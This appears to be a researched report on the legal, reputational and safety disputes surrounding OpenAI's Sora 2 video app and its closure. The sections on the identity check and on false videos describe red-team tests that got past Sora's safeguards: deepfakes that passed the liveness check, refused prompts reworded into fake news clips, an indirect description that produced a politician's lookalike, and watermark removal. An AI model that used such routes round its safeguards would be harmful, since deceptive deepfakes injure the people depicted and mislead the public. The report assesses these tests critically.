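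On 20 October both agencies joined Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, the Association of Talent Agents and OpenAI in a much friendlier statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reprints. OpenAI "expressed regret" for what it called unintentional generations, said it had strengthened its guardrails, and promised to respond quickly to complaints. Cranston thanked the company. Sean Astin, the union's president, spoke of a "positive resolution" but added that the policy "must be durable". TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that OpenAI apologised, which is slightly stronger than the statement's wording.

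OpenAI already had an opt-in rule for living people, as the statement confirms, so its only real concession was a promise to enforce the rule better. The parties announced no payment to Cranston and no outside audit, and they did not describe what OpenAI had changed in its filters. This dispute, over a faulty filter, was much easier to settle than the one over characters, where the studios objected to the rule itself.

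The agreement is some evidence that the disputes did not lead directly to the closure. Three weeks after the launch, the performers' main representatives publicly thanked OpenAI. Their statement contained no threat and did not ask OpenAI to withdraw the app, although they could have turned against the company again if the filters kept failing.

### Support for the NO FAKES Act

The parties also endorsed the NO FAKES Act in the statement. This proposed federal law would prohibit unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA had campaigned for the bill when its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and described it as a national, consent-based framework. Altman said OpenAI had supported an earlier version in 2024. The bill was still pending in October 2025, so it gave Cranston no legal claim over the Sora videos.

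OpenAI had good reason to support a national standard, since it would rather follow one rule than a different one in each state, and its own policy already required living people's consent. Until Congress passed the bill, supporting it also required nothing of the company.

Courts might strike down such a law. Jameson Spivack of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told TIME that laws against deepfakes raise free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. That August, a federal judge had struck down a California law on election deepfakes after Elon Musk's company X challenged it.

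### Getting past the identity check

The Cranston case showed that the filters had failed for at least one actor, but not how often they failed. None of the several tests measured the failure rate directly.

Reality Defender, a company that sells tools for detecting deepfakes, attacked the cameo recording. Its researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers to pass the liveness check as those people. Ostrovsky (2025) reports in the TIME article *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* that they got through within 24 hours and succeeded with every likeness they tried. This failure is serious because an impostor who passes the check can also choose who may use the victim's face, and the victim might never learn that the cameo exists.

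OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a "sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening its protections. Ben Colman, Reality Defender's chief executive, said a smart 10th grader could have done it with ordinary tools, but he has a commercial interest in the matter. Ostrovsky does not say how many people the researchers impersonated, so the perfect success rate could come from only a few cases, although a fraudster targeting one person would need to succeed only once.

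### Tests of false videos

A second group of tests checked whether Sora would make convincing videos of events that never happened. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025), written for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, reports tests of 20 false claims that had recently spread online. If the app refused a prompt, the testers reworded it up to twice. Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, and another showed a toddler in the custody of US immigration officers.

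The 80% figure is therefore a success rate after up to three attempts, on a small sample. It is also weak evidence of how well Sora protected well-known people, because Rubinson and Chomnalez left out six claims about named public officials, whom the app was supposed to block. They tried a few such prompts separately. Sora blocked a prompt that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October an indirect description produced a lookalike. The same prompt failed on 15 and 16 October, and similar attempts with Donald Trump and Elon Musk failed too. OpenAI may have tightened the filter after 10 October, which would fit with the other restrictions it was introducing at the time.

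OpenAI reported far better results from its own launch tests. According to its system card, the filters caught between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category. The company had collected thousands of prompts designed to defeat the filters and ran them through a version of the model without the usual restrictions. The categories were sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion, extremism, and sexual content that used a real person's likeness, where the filters caught 98.4%. No category covered fake news reports or harmless-looking videos of people who had not agreed, so OpenAI could score well even if users could still generate videos of Cranston.

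In the same table, the filters blocked harmless videos by mistake about 1% to 5% of the time. These figures predate the October restrictions. OpenAI did not publish matching figures for November or December, so the two periods can't be compared to test the idea that stricter filters drove users away.

### Watermarks and detection

OpenAI also relied on labels to identify Sora videos shared elsewhere. Rubinson and Chomnalez removed the visible watermark in about four minutes with a free online tool, which left some blurring. They also found three Sora videos that people were sharing as proof that police had pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. The videos drew millions of views, and many viewers seemed to believe them even though the watermark was still on them.

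Shen and colleagues found that some people commenting on Sora videos checked physical details to judge whether the videos were real. This gets less reliable as the models improve. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director at the CIA, told TIME that spotting deepfakes by eye was becoming nearly impossible.

Chatbots also often failed to identify Sora videos as AI-generated. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested three chatbots in January 2026 on 20 Sora videos, asking whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated. When the videos had no watermarks, xAI's Grok failed in 38 of 40 answers, OpenAI's ChatGPT in 37 and Google's Gemini in 31. When they had watermarks, Gemini made no mistakes, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok 30%. The study counted refusals to answer as failures. That is reasonable from the view of a user who wants to know whether a video is real,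 but it overstates how often the chatbots wrongly labelled videos as real.

OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but said it had internal tools that could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy". If so, OpenAI could check whether a suspicious clip came from Sora, but someone who found a fake video of themselves on another website could not use ChatGPT to check it.

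Child-safety tests produced more bad publicity. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media for families, found in an assessment published on 23 October that Sora posed unacceptable risks to teenagers. The campaign group Ekō opened four accounts registered to 13- and 14-year-olds and generated 22 harmful videos, according to Futurism. Ekō said in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that these included videos of school shootings and self-harm. The 22 videos show that the teen protections could fail, but the failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

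Most of the false news videos and the harmful teen videos did not involve a rights holder. An invented election official, for example, has no likeness to protect. These findings could have damaged OpenAI's reputation, but they are weak evidence that likeness claims in particular led to the closure.

### The demand for withdrawal

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, demanded in a letter to Altman dated 10 November 2025 that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2 from public use. The demand covered the iPhone and Android apps, the website and access to the model through Microsoft's cloud service. The group sent copies to the oversight committees of both houses of Congress and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

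J.B. Branch, who signed the letter, cited the Cranston and King cases, the fetish videos, the identity check that Reality Defender had passed, and NewsGuard's 16 false claims. He argued that OpenAI had rushed the release to be first, and that the danger to trust in video far outweighed the fun. He called for an "immediate, indefinite suspension" in one place and a "pause" in another. CyberScoop's *Advocacy group calls on OpenAI to address Sora 2’s deepfake risks* describes this as a request to take the app offline temporarily while OpenAI worked with outside experts.

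The letter describes real failures but overstates them by calling the safeguards non-existent in practice. Sora had refused to make videos of four of NewsGuard's claims and had blocked the attempts to depict Trump and Musk. Branch's point about who had to act is stronger. Fortune (2025), in its coverage of the letter, reported that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from estates and the actors' union. OpenAI already had a rule for living public figures, but it apparently took an outcry to make the rule work.

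Public Citizen had no characters to license and no performers to represent, so a share of Sora's revenue or a better filter would have been less likely to satisfy it than to satisfy a studio or union. Its demand came closest to what OpenAI eventually did. But OpenAI kept the app open for more than four months after the letter and expanded the app and the API in March. Any influence the letter had probably came from adding to the bad publicity.

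On 4 December 2025 the Business & Human Rights Centre, a nonprofit that asks companies to answer allegations of abuse, invited OpenAI to respond to criticism of deceptive Sora videos of immigration raids. OpenAI replied eight days later (Business & Human Rights Centre, *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid*, 2025).

### People already harmed

After the app closed, civil society groups complained that OpenAI had left people without redress for "reverberating" harms, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*.

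Their complaint follows from how the consent system worked. A person could delete a video inside Sora, but that did not remove copies on TikTok, X or Instagram. They would have to ask each website separately to take those down. After the app closed, people could no longer use it to review videos and report abuse, but copies elsewhere could keep circulating.

US law offered only partial help. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a request. Enforcement was due to begin in May 2026, shortly after the app's last day. There is little reason to link the two dates, because the duty applied to platforms generally and concerned intimate images, which Sora already tried to block. It would not clearly have covered a video of King in a grocery store, or even the fetish videos without nudity.

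OpenAI could have done more after the closure by helping people find Sora videos of their likeness on other sites, since it said it could trace Sora videos by image and sound. That would have taken staff and money for a product that no longer existed.

### The safeguards in March 2026

OpenAI last set out Sora's protections in *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026). Much of it repeated the launch announcement. The app still scanned transcripts of speech, kept mature content away from teenagers and stopped adults from starting conversations with them. Users could now report characters and direct messages as well as videos, profiles and comments, and blocking someone also prevented that person from using the blocker's character.

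The post also described a strict mode for people who had recorded their likeness, which limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. According to the *Characters* page, it applied to users whom the person did not follow. Strict mode could have prevented some of the harassment that Public Citizen had described, if the person knew about the setting and turned it on.

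OpenAI had loosened other protections. At launch it had said that all videos carried a visible watermark, but now it said that "many" did. Subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan could download videos without a watermark if their own character was the only one that appeared. The post did not mention dead public figures or the right of their estates to object. OpenAI said it blocked music that imitated "living artists" or existing works, which left it unclear whether it also blocked music in the style of a dead singer.

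The biggest change relaxed the launch limits on photos, letting users turn pictures of their family and friends into videos if they declared that everyone shown had consented. The people in the photos did not have to record anything or confirm their agreement to OpenAI, so the check depended on the uploader's honesty. OpenAI tried to make up for this with stricter filters than it used for characters, even stricter ones for children, and a watermark on every shared video of this kind.

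OpenAI seems to have thought it could manage the risk of likeness claims well enough to allow more real people to be depicted in Sora, even though its filters had already failed to protect Cranston and others. A company trying to escape such claims would be unlikely to start accepting photos of people on a user's word.

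## Court records: what was filed and what was not

The only court orders known to have restricted Sora before the closure concerned the name of its cameo feature. That name was a registered trademark of Cameo, a company that has sold personalised videos by celebrities since 2017.

Cameo wrote to OpenAI on 10 October 2025 to ask it to rename the feature. OpenAI refused on 22 October. On 28 October Cameo sued in a federal court in California under its corporate name, Baron App. On 30 October it applied for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts a few weeks.

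Some celebrities were on both Cameo and Sora, according to Cameo's *Plaintiff’s Complaint for Trademark Infringement, Trademark Dilution, and Unfair Competition* (2025). Ricky Berwick, an internet comedian, had recorded more than 3,000 videos for Cameo's customers and had also let Sora's users generate videos with his likeness. A fan could buy a greeting from Berwick or generate one, and people called both "cameos". The case did not involve copyright. It also did not involve deepfakes of unwilling people, because the celebrities named in the complaint had agreed to appear in Sora.

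### Judge Lee's reasons

Judge Eumi Lee granted the temporary order on 21 November. Cameo had to show that it would probably win the case and would probably suffer harm that money could not repair. It also had to show that the balance of hardship and the public interest favoured an order. Lee explained her decision in *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

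The parties mainly disputed whether "cameo" describes the feature or only suggests it. Trademark law gives weak protection to a descriptive name, because competitors need ordinary words to say what they sell. A suggestive name, which takes some imagination to connect with the product, gets stronger protection. The US trademark office had registered "Cameo" without asking for proof that the public associated the word with the company. Lee took this as evidence that the name was suggestive, and found that OpenAI had not rebutted it.

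OpenAI replied that it used the word "cameo" only in its dictionary sense, for "short video appearances of people". Trademark law allows this under a defence called classic fair use, which is separate from fair use in copyright. But the dictionaries defined the word more narrowly than OpenAI did. One defined a cameo as a brief appearance by a prominent actor or celebrity, as in a film scene, while Sora's feature also put ordinary users and their pets into videos. Lee added that if people online now used the word for any short video of a person, they may have picked that up from Cameo.

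Lee pointed to ordinary users and pets to show that the word didn't describe the feature, but relied on celebrity greetings to show that people would confuse the two services. There is some tension between these points, because the celebrity videos come closest to the word's dictionary meaning. OpenAI could have argued this on appeal, though it would still have had to explain why it needed the word when, as Cameo pointed out, "avatar" was available.

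Courts in California weigh eight factors to decide whether confusion is likely. Lee gave most weight to four: the strength of the name, how closely the services were related, how similar the two names were, and how much care customers would take. OpenAI was using the identical word. A generated birthday message from Jake Paul might look just like a real one, and Sora's watermark didn't rule out confusion, because viewers might think the two companies were partners. Lee gave little weight to the evidence of actual confusion, which was thin. People had tagged Cameo's accounts in posts about Sora videos, and at least one customer had sent Cameo a question about Sora's feature.

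Cameo said OpenAI would tie the Cameo brand to "AI slop and deepfakes featuring celebrities". Lee agreed that people would start to associate the name with mass-produced AI videos, and that money couldn't repair the damage. OpenAI argued that an order would hurt the launch of Sora, but Lee answered that any such harm came from OpenAI's own likely infringement. OpenAI also wanted Cameo to post a significant bond to cover OpenAI's losses if the order proved wrong, but it proposed no amount and Lee set none.

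A judge accepted that association with Sora's celebrity videos could damage a brand, which slightly supports the idea that Sora had become a burden on OpenAI's reputation. But Cameo's business depends on its videos being authentic, so it had much more to lose from that association than an AI company did.

### What the orders changed

The *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) barred OpenAI from using "Cameo", or similar names such as "Kameo", for any feature of Sora or a later video product in the United States. It did not forbid making videos of anyone, so users could still generate videos of Jake Paul, and OpenAI did not have to change its consent checks or filters.

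OpenAI renamed the feature "Characters", according to The American Bazaar. The order was due to expire on 22 December, but Lee extended it by 45 days at a hearing on 19 December to allow more time to decide on a longer ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025).

On 14 February 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction barring OpenAI from using the name while the lawsuit continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). Her reasoning followed the November order. The American Bazaar quotes her finding that the name "suggests rather than describes the feature". Wong's *OpenAI blocked from using Cameo name for its AI video features* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who disagreed that anyone could claim exclusive ownership of the word.

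OpenAI had already made the change the injunction required, so the injunction is much weaker evidence that the disputes led directly to Sora 2's closure than its date makes it seem.

### The appeal and the closure

OpenAI filed a notice of appeal on 11 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Taking Trademark Suit ‘Cameo’ Label Ban to Ninth Circuit* (2026). The company announced Sora's closure thirteen days later. On 16 April it asked to drop the appeal and gave the end of Sora as the reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026).

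OpenAI started an appeal over the name of one of Sora's features, and expanded the API the day after filing the notice. Both steps would be odd if the injunction had pushed it towards closing Sora. The dates suggest that the closure ended the appeal, and nothing in them indicates that the lawsuit caused the closure.

The court filings prove very little about what executives intended in early March. A party normally has 30 days to appeal an injunction, and OpenAI filed on the 25th. A notice of appeal is a short document, and a company that misses the deadline loses its chance to appeal. OpenAI's lawyers might have filed one even if they knew that Sora's future was in doubt, and they may not have known. OpenAI had also appealed a similar order before, in the Ninth Circuit's *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc.* (2025), where OpenAI, Altman and the designer Jony Ive challenged a temporary order against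 using the name "IO" for products.

Cameo's lawsuit continued after the appeal was dropped. In January OpenAI had asked Lee to dismiss one part of it, the dilution claim, according to Law360's *Baron App, Inc. d/b/a/ Cameo v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Dilution law protects a famous name from losing its distinctiveness even when nobody is confused, and OpenAI said Cameo was not famous enough. OpenAI cited, among other things, Cameo's short history and its mentions on only three television shows, according to Mondaq.

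As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of a settlement, trial or ruling on that claim. Cameo now has less need for an injunction, but it could still seek money for the roughly seven weeks OpenAI used the name.

### Other lawsuits over Sora

OverDrive sued OpenAI in Ohio on 19 November 2025 over the name "Sora", which OverDrive had used since 2018 for its digital library app for schools. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Infringes Sora Library App Trademark, OverDrive Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI had told OverDrive its Sora was a ChatGPT feature and not a separate product, then launched it as a separate app. Publishers Weekly reports that OverDrive also objected to the icon and colours.

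This case was a bigger threat than Cameo's because renaming a whole app is harder than renaming one feature. But a new name would have resolved most of the complaint, and no court seems to have ordered a name change before the closure.

A third lawsuit concerned how OpenAI had trained Sora. Ted Entertainment, the company behind the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions, sued together with two golf channels on 3 April 2026, ten days after OpenAI announced the closure. They brought similar cases against Apple and Amazon the same day, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Ted Entertainment Sues OpenAI Apple Amazon DMCA 2026* (2026).

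Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI bypassed YouTube's technical barriers to download millions of videos. YouTube lets people stream videos but restricts access to the files, for example by blocking internet addresses that make too many requests. US law forbids getting around such barriers. The creators who sued didn't need registered copyrights to bring this claim, which matters because most YouTube videos are unregistered.

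The creators' evidence that OpenAI used their videos is indirect. OpenAI said in 2024 that it trained Sora partly on "industry-standard machine learning datasets". The creators name four well-known datasets that contain links to YouTube videos, so anyone who trains on them must first download the videos. They add that outside teams trying to reproduce Sora used some of these datasets. This makes the allegation plausible, but OpenAI could have obtained its videos in other ways. The 2024 statement was also about the original Sora, not Sora 2.

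The creators are suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. They count every clip as a separate act, and one of the four datasets has about 130 million clips. If the lawsuit covered all of those clips and a court accepted this way of counting, the minimum for that dataset would be $26 billion, though a court is unlikely to award anything close to that.

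The lawsuit can't have caused the closure, because it came afterwards. The creators' lawyers were already at work by 11 March, when, according to the complaint, YouTube's terms of service were visited. OpenAI might have heard from them before 24 March, but there is no public sign that it did. The basic allegation was not new. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Using YouTube Videos Without Creators’ Consent* (2024) that another YouTube creator, David Millette, had sued OpenAI in August 2024 for allegedly transcribing videos to train its models.

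### Why no studio sued

No major film studio seems to have sued OpenAI over Sora's videos. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) lists 139 US copyright cases against AI companies as of 31 August 2026. Newspapers, authors and encyclopedia publishers are among those suing OpenAI, but no film studio is. There seem to be no reports of a studio suing it by early December.

The list leaves out cases based only on the right of publicity. No performer or estate appears to have sued over a Sora video either, but a small claim in a state court could easily have gone unnoticed.

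OpenAI's quick concessions probably explain part of this. It gave way to the King estate on October 16 and resolved its dispute with Bryan Cranston on October 20. On October 22 it refused Cameo, which sued within a week and cited the speed of OpenAI's response to the King videos as proof that changing the name would be easy. Del Barco (2025) reported that OpenAI also promised to keep well-known characters out of its public feed and take down existing videos that broke the new rules. Rights holders who were getting much of what they wanted had less reason to sue. But the concessions did not cancel any claim over videos from the first week, and copyright owners generally have three years to sue.

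Private talks may also have helped prevent lawsuits. Fortune reported that OpenAI spent a week in early November responding to the Japanese trade association's complaints. Talks like these don't appear in court records, so the absence of a lawsuit doesn't mean that nobody threatened one.

The hope of a licence best explains why Disney, which sued the makers of two other generators, did not sue OpenAI but signed an agreement with it in December. This explanation is less convincing for studios without an agreement, unless they were waiting to see how Disney's turned out.

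The app's short life is a weaker explanation for why the studios did not sue. Cameo was ready to sue within a month of the launch, although a copyright case over many films takes more preparation than a dispute over one word. Once OpenAI had announced the closure, a studio no longer needed a court to stop the app and could sue only for money. The studios could also wait for their existing cases against other companies to settle the law.

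Uncertain law was probably a bigger obstacle for performers and estates. *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out that not every state has a right of publicity.

When OpenAI decided to close Sora, no studio was suing it over the model, and no judge had restricted what the model could generate. The absence of a studio lawsuit is moderate evidence that the disputes did not directly cause the closure. A serious private threat could still have worried the company, but that claim would need evidence.

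### How large the damages could have been

A studio that did sue could have asked for statutory damages, the fixed range of awards for each infringed work. Suppose it proved that Sora had infringed 200 of its works. The number is only an illustration, though it is close to the number of characters in Disney's licence. (A character isn't the same as a work, since one film can contain dozens.)

| Award for each work | Total for 200 works |
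|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $150,000 |
| $30,000, the most without wilful infringement | $6 million |
| $150,000, the most for wilful infringement | $30 million |

The $30 million figure depends on the studio owning all 200 works and having registered them in the US before the infringement began. Many Japanese publishers may not have registered their works in time, which would have limited them to their actual losses and OpenAI's profits from the copying. The figure also depends on a court holding OpenAI responsible for what users generated, rejecting fair use for every work, finding every infringement wilful and awarding the maximum each time.

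Each of these steps is open to dispute. To show wilfulness, a studio could point out that Disney had told OpenAI to exclude all of Disney's works and that *Star Wars* videos appeared anyway. OpenAI could answer that it had installed filters and honestly believed many of the clips were fair use.

Fair use is also hard to predict. In January 2026, two months before the closure, Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) still described it as the central unresolved issue in cases about training. A July summary by Contreras (2026) lists one ruling against an AI developer and two that accepted fair use for training, one of them because the plaintiffs' lawyers had argued the case poorly. Those rulings concerned training on text, so they would give only limited guidance on a Sora clip of a famous character.

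So a court could have awarded at most $30 million in statutory damages for these 200 works, and it could have awarded less. OpenAI's total liability might have been higher, because a studio with 1,000 infringed works could have asked for up to $150 million, and several studios could have sued at once. A court could also have ordered OpenAI to stop generating their characters, which might have worried the company more than the money.

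Statutory damages are counted per work infringed, not per video, so a million clips copying the same film count once. Potential damages would therefore have grown quickly in the first weeks, when users were trying many different characters, and more slowly once the filters were blocking most of them. By March 2026, closing Sora could prevent new claims but would not remove claims over earlier videos.

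## The Disney agreement and its end

On 11 December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced that Disney would license more than 200 of its characters to Sora for three years. Ten weeks earlier Disney had refused to let the app use any of them. The agreement ended on 24 March 2026, when OpenAI announced Sora's closure.

### The terms

Disney and OpenAI (2025) published the terms in a joint release. Sora users would be able to generate short videos with animated, masked and creature characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, along with their costumes, vehicles and settings. They could also put the same characters into still images in ChatGPT. Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos. The companies expected these features to start in early 2026.

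The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. Darth Vader could be included because his mask hides the actor's face, but Han Solo and Iron Man were licensed only in animated or illustrated form. Users could have generated a cartoon Han Solo without Harrison Ford's face, or Woody from *Toy Story* without Tom Hanks's voice.

Users also could not show the characters with sex, drugs or alcohol, or alongside other companies' characters, according to a New York Times report cited in *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*. The Decoder reported that Disney could set and adjust the safety rules for its characters in Sora.

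Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become a major customer, building products on OpenAI's API and giving ChatGPT to its employees. When the companies announced these plans, they still had to negotiate final contracts, get board approvals and meet the usual closing conditions.

### A licence without a cash fee

OpenAI would have paid Disney no cash for the licence to use its characters, according to Ghaffary and Buckley in *OpenAI deal to license Disney characters is entirely in stock*, a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources. Disney would instead have received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, usually at a price fixed in advance. The warrants would have been worth something only if OpenAI's shares rose above that price. Both companies declined to comment, and the number of warrants and their price don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell what the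 licence was worth.

Some people in the licensing business thought Disney had made a bad bargain. The Licensing Letter quotes Karl Haller, a consultant at IBM, as putting Disney's return at "Negative $1 billion". That is unfair, because the billion would have bought shares that Disney could later sell. Disney was to invest at a $500 billion valuation. Shortly before the closure, OpenAI announced a much larger funding round at $730 billion. At that valuation, Disney's shares would have been worth roughly $1.46 billion on paper, assuming OpenAI issued no new shares in between.

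The complaint that the people who made the characters would get little has more merit. The Decoder reports that Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, said creative professionals would be compensated through licensing fees. It is hard to see how that would have worked without a cash fee, unless Disney paid them from its own funds.

Under the arrangement, the licence itself did not strain OpenAI's cash, so the price of Disney's characters is an unlikely reason for closing Sora.

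### From objecting to licensing

Disney opted out in Sora 2's first week, as Reuters' *OpenAI unveils copyright controls as Disney rejects Sora app* (2025) reported. It also told OpenAI in a letter that copying or displaying its characters without authorization "is copyright infringement", according to TheWrap.

Disney was also negotiating with OpenAI. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, describes Altman working with Iger, apparently before the app came out, on a deal to bring Disney's characters to Sora. Disney would have struggled to sell permission to use Darth Vader while OpenAI was letting everyone use him for free. The October letter may therefore have been partly a bargaining position, and Disney's change of mind by December may have been smaller than it looked.

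Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, told Roytburg (2025), in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*, that AI companies were licensing outputs that would otherwise infringe, not the right to train. He said an AI company must either filter prompts and videos aggressively, so that it never shows Darth Vader by accident, or get permission to show him. Sag thinks that AI companies have a very strong case that training is fair use, but that this case starts to fail if a model reproduces what it memorised. The licence would have removed that danger for 200 characters.

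Disney guards its characters unusually closely. Its rules for princess merchandise, for example, forbade the princesses to look at each other, according to TheWrap's *RIP Sora*. Disney was also still willing to confront AI companies, and sent Google a cease-and-desist letter the day before announcing the agreement with OpenAI. But it was putting less pressure on OpenAI. In February Iger told investors that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. In March OpenAI was testing a business version of Sora, which selected Disney executives would have used for work such as marketing campaigns and special effects. Disney expected to introduce it as early as the spring, Jin and Toonkel reported.

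This is strong evidence that legal pressure from Disney did not directly cause the closure. If OpenAI had closed Sora for fear of Disney's lawyers, it would more likely have done so in October, when Disney was accusing it of infringement, than in March, when Disney was preparing to use Sora. The companies announced no settlement of Disney's claims over the early videos, but Disney had little reason to sue a company it was about to invest in.

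The agreement also counts against the explanation that the disputes contributed to Sora's closure by harming OpenAI's reputation. Disney, which sells family entertainment and was very careful about its image, was willing to endorse Sora less than two months after the King videos. OpenAI might still have found Sora embarrassing for other reasons.

The Disney agreement also helps test whether the disputes led to Sora's closure by reducing use of the app. If people lost interest because OpenAI had blocked their favourite characters, the licence might have brought them back by legally returning more than 200 famous characters to the app. OpenAI closed Sora before finding out whether that would work, and there seem to be no reports that the licensed characters ever reached the app. Either OpenAI didn't expect the characters to bring enough people back, or it no longer wanted a more popular Sora.

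The first possibility is quite plausible. Many of the best-known early videos used Pikachu or SpongeBob, which Disney doesn't own, and much of the fun came from putting characters in situations their owners would never have allowed. Disney's rules would have barred users from showing Darth Vader drunk or with SpongeBob. So OpenAI's decision not to wait weakens the argument that the disputes contributed to the closure by reducing use, but doesn't refute it.

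### The people it did not satisfy

The Disney licence did not settle OpenAI's disputes with other rights holders. No other member of the Motion Picture Association seems to have licensed its characters for use in Sora, although Ghaffary and Buckley say OpenAI had spent months discussing Sora's creative and commercial potential with the biggest studio owners, including the owners of Universal and Warner Bros. The Japanese publishers had no licensing agreement with OpenAI either.

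The agreement might even have made those disputes harder to settle. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University said it might help OpenAI set a copyright precedent, according to The National's *What Disney and OpenAI's Sora deal means for Mickey Mouse* (2025). But a precedent of paying for licences can weaken the paying company's fair use defence. After December, a studio could argue that there was a market for licences to AI companies and that OpenAI was taking its characters without buying one. Other studios would also have known roughly what to ask for.

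The actors' union SAG-AFTRA said it would "closely monitor" the agreement to make sure it complied with union contracts and laws on voice and likeness, according to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025). Disney and OpenAI had both given the union assurances. Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026) says Hollywood's unions "were not impressed", which is harsher than anything in SAG-AFTRA's statement. The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices, which removed the union's most obvious complaint.

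The agreement did less for the people who draw and write the characters. Dana Terrace, who created the animated series *The Owl House* for Disney, warned fans that they would be paying to make things they wouldn't own. Other filmmakers disliked strangers using their creations in clips without their consent, TheWrap reported in *RIP Sora*. Some people at Disney worried that this would put off talented directors and showrunners. Critics also complained that AI videos would degrade Disney+.

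TheWrap published these accounts from inside Disney after the agreement had collapsed, when people could safely say they had never liked it. The accounts are still believable because Disney controls its characters closely, down to where its princesses look, and would not easily let the public use them. Laura Martin, an analyst at Needham & Co., called the outcome smart for Disney because it reduced friction with talent during union negotiations.

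All of this gave Disney reasons to leave. Those reasons would help explain Sora's closure only if Disney had begun to back out before 24 March and OpenAI had acted on that.

### How Disney found out

On the evening of Monday 23 March, the day before the announcement, teams from OpenAI and Disney met about a project linked to Sora, according to *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. Thirty minutes after the meeting, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora altogether. "It was a big rug-pull," said an anonymous person familiar with the matter. Two other people told Reuters that the deal had never closed and no money had changed hands.

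Jin and Toonkel give a different time, saying that many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before OpenAI announced it on Tuesday. Altman said on the podcast *Mostly Human* that he had told Disney's leaders himself. He called Josh D'Amaro, who had just succeeded Iger as chief executive, and D'Amaro's first words were "I get it", according to Ace in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Felt ‘Terrible’ Telling Josh D’Amaro About Sora Shutdown*.

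These accounts are consistent if they concern different people. Altman could have called D'Amaro first, the Disney team could have heard on Monday evening, and many other executives could have heard only on Tuesday, though it would be a little odd for a working team to know before its own executives. Some members of OpenAI's Sora team also learned of the closure only on Tuesday morning, so the OpenAI staff at Monday's meeting may not have known about it.

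Two details in later coverage are less reliable. Fortune (2026) repeats the 30-minute story but says Disney "executives" learned after the meeting. If that meant all Disney's executives, it would contradict Jin and Toonkel, but it is probably a loose retelling of the Reuters story. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* says Altman gave Iger and D'Amaro a "heads up prior to the decision". But in the remarks it quotes, Altman talks about disappointing a partner, which sounds more like a call about a decision he had already made. Neither TheWrap nor Ace gives the time of the call, so it could have come days or only hours before the announcement.

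### Did Disney's withdrawal cause the closure?

The order of events makes it very unlikely that Disney's withdrawal caused the closure. The Information's *OpenAI Wrongfoots Disney* says that OpenAI decided to shut Sora and that Disney abandoned the whole agreement "in response". Disney was surprised by the news on Monday evening, which it could not have been if its own withdrawal had led to it. Its public statement also fits this order. Disney said that it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business", appreciated the "constructive collaboration", and would keep working with AI platforms that respected intellectual property and creators' rights.

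Reports differ on who ended the partnership. Axios reported on the day of the closure that OpenAI was winding down its work with Disney, while Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) said both companies were winding it down. In both accounts, the partnership ended because Sora was shutting down.

Perhaps the negotiations were going badly, and OpenAI gave up on Sora partly because it no longer expected Disney to sign. Michael Traube, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, thinks the two sides might never have agreed on final terms. In the firm's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, he points to the difficulty of structuring the deal and to Disney's absence from OpenAI's latest funding round. He says that it is unclear whether there was "some sort of discord" and that OpenAI had no obligation to warn Disney.

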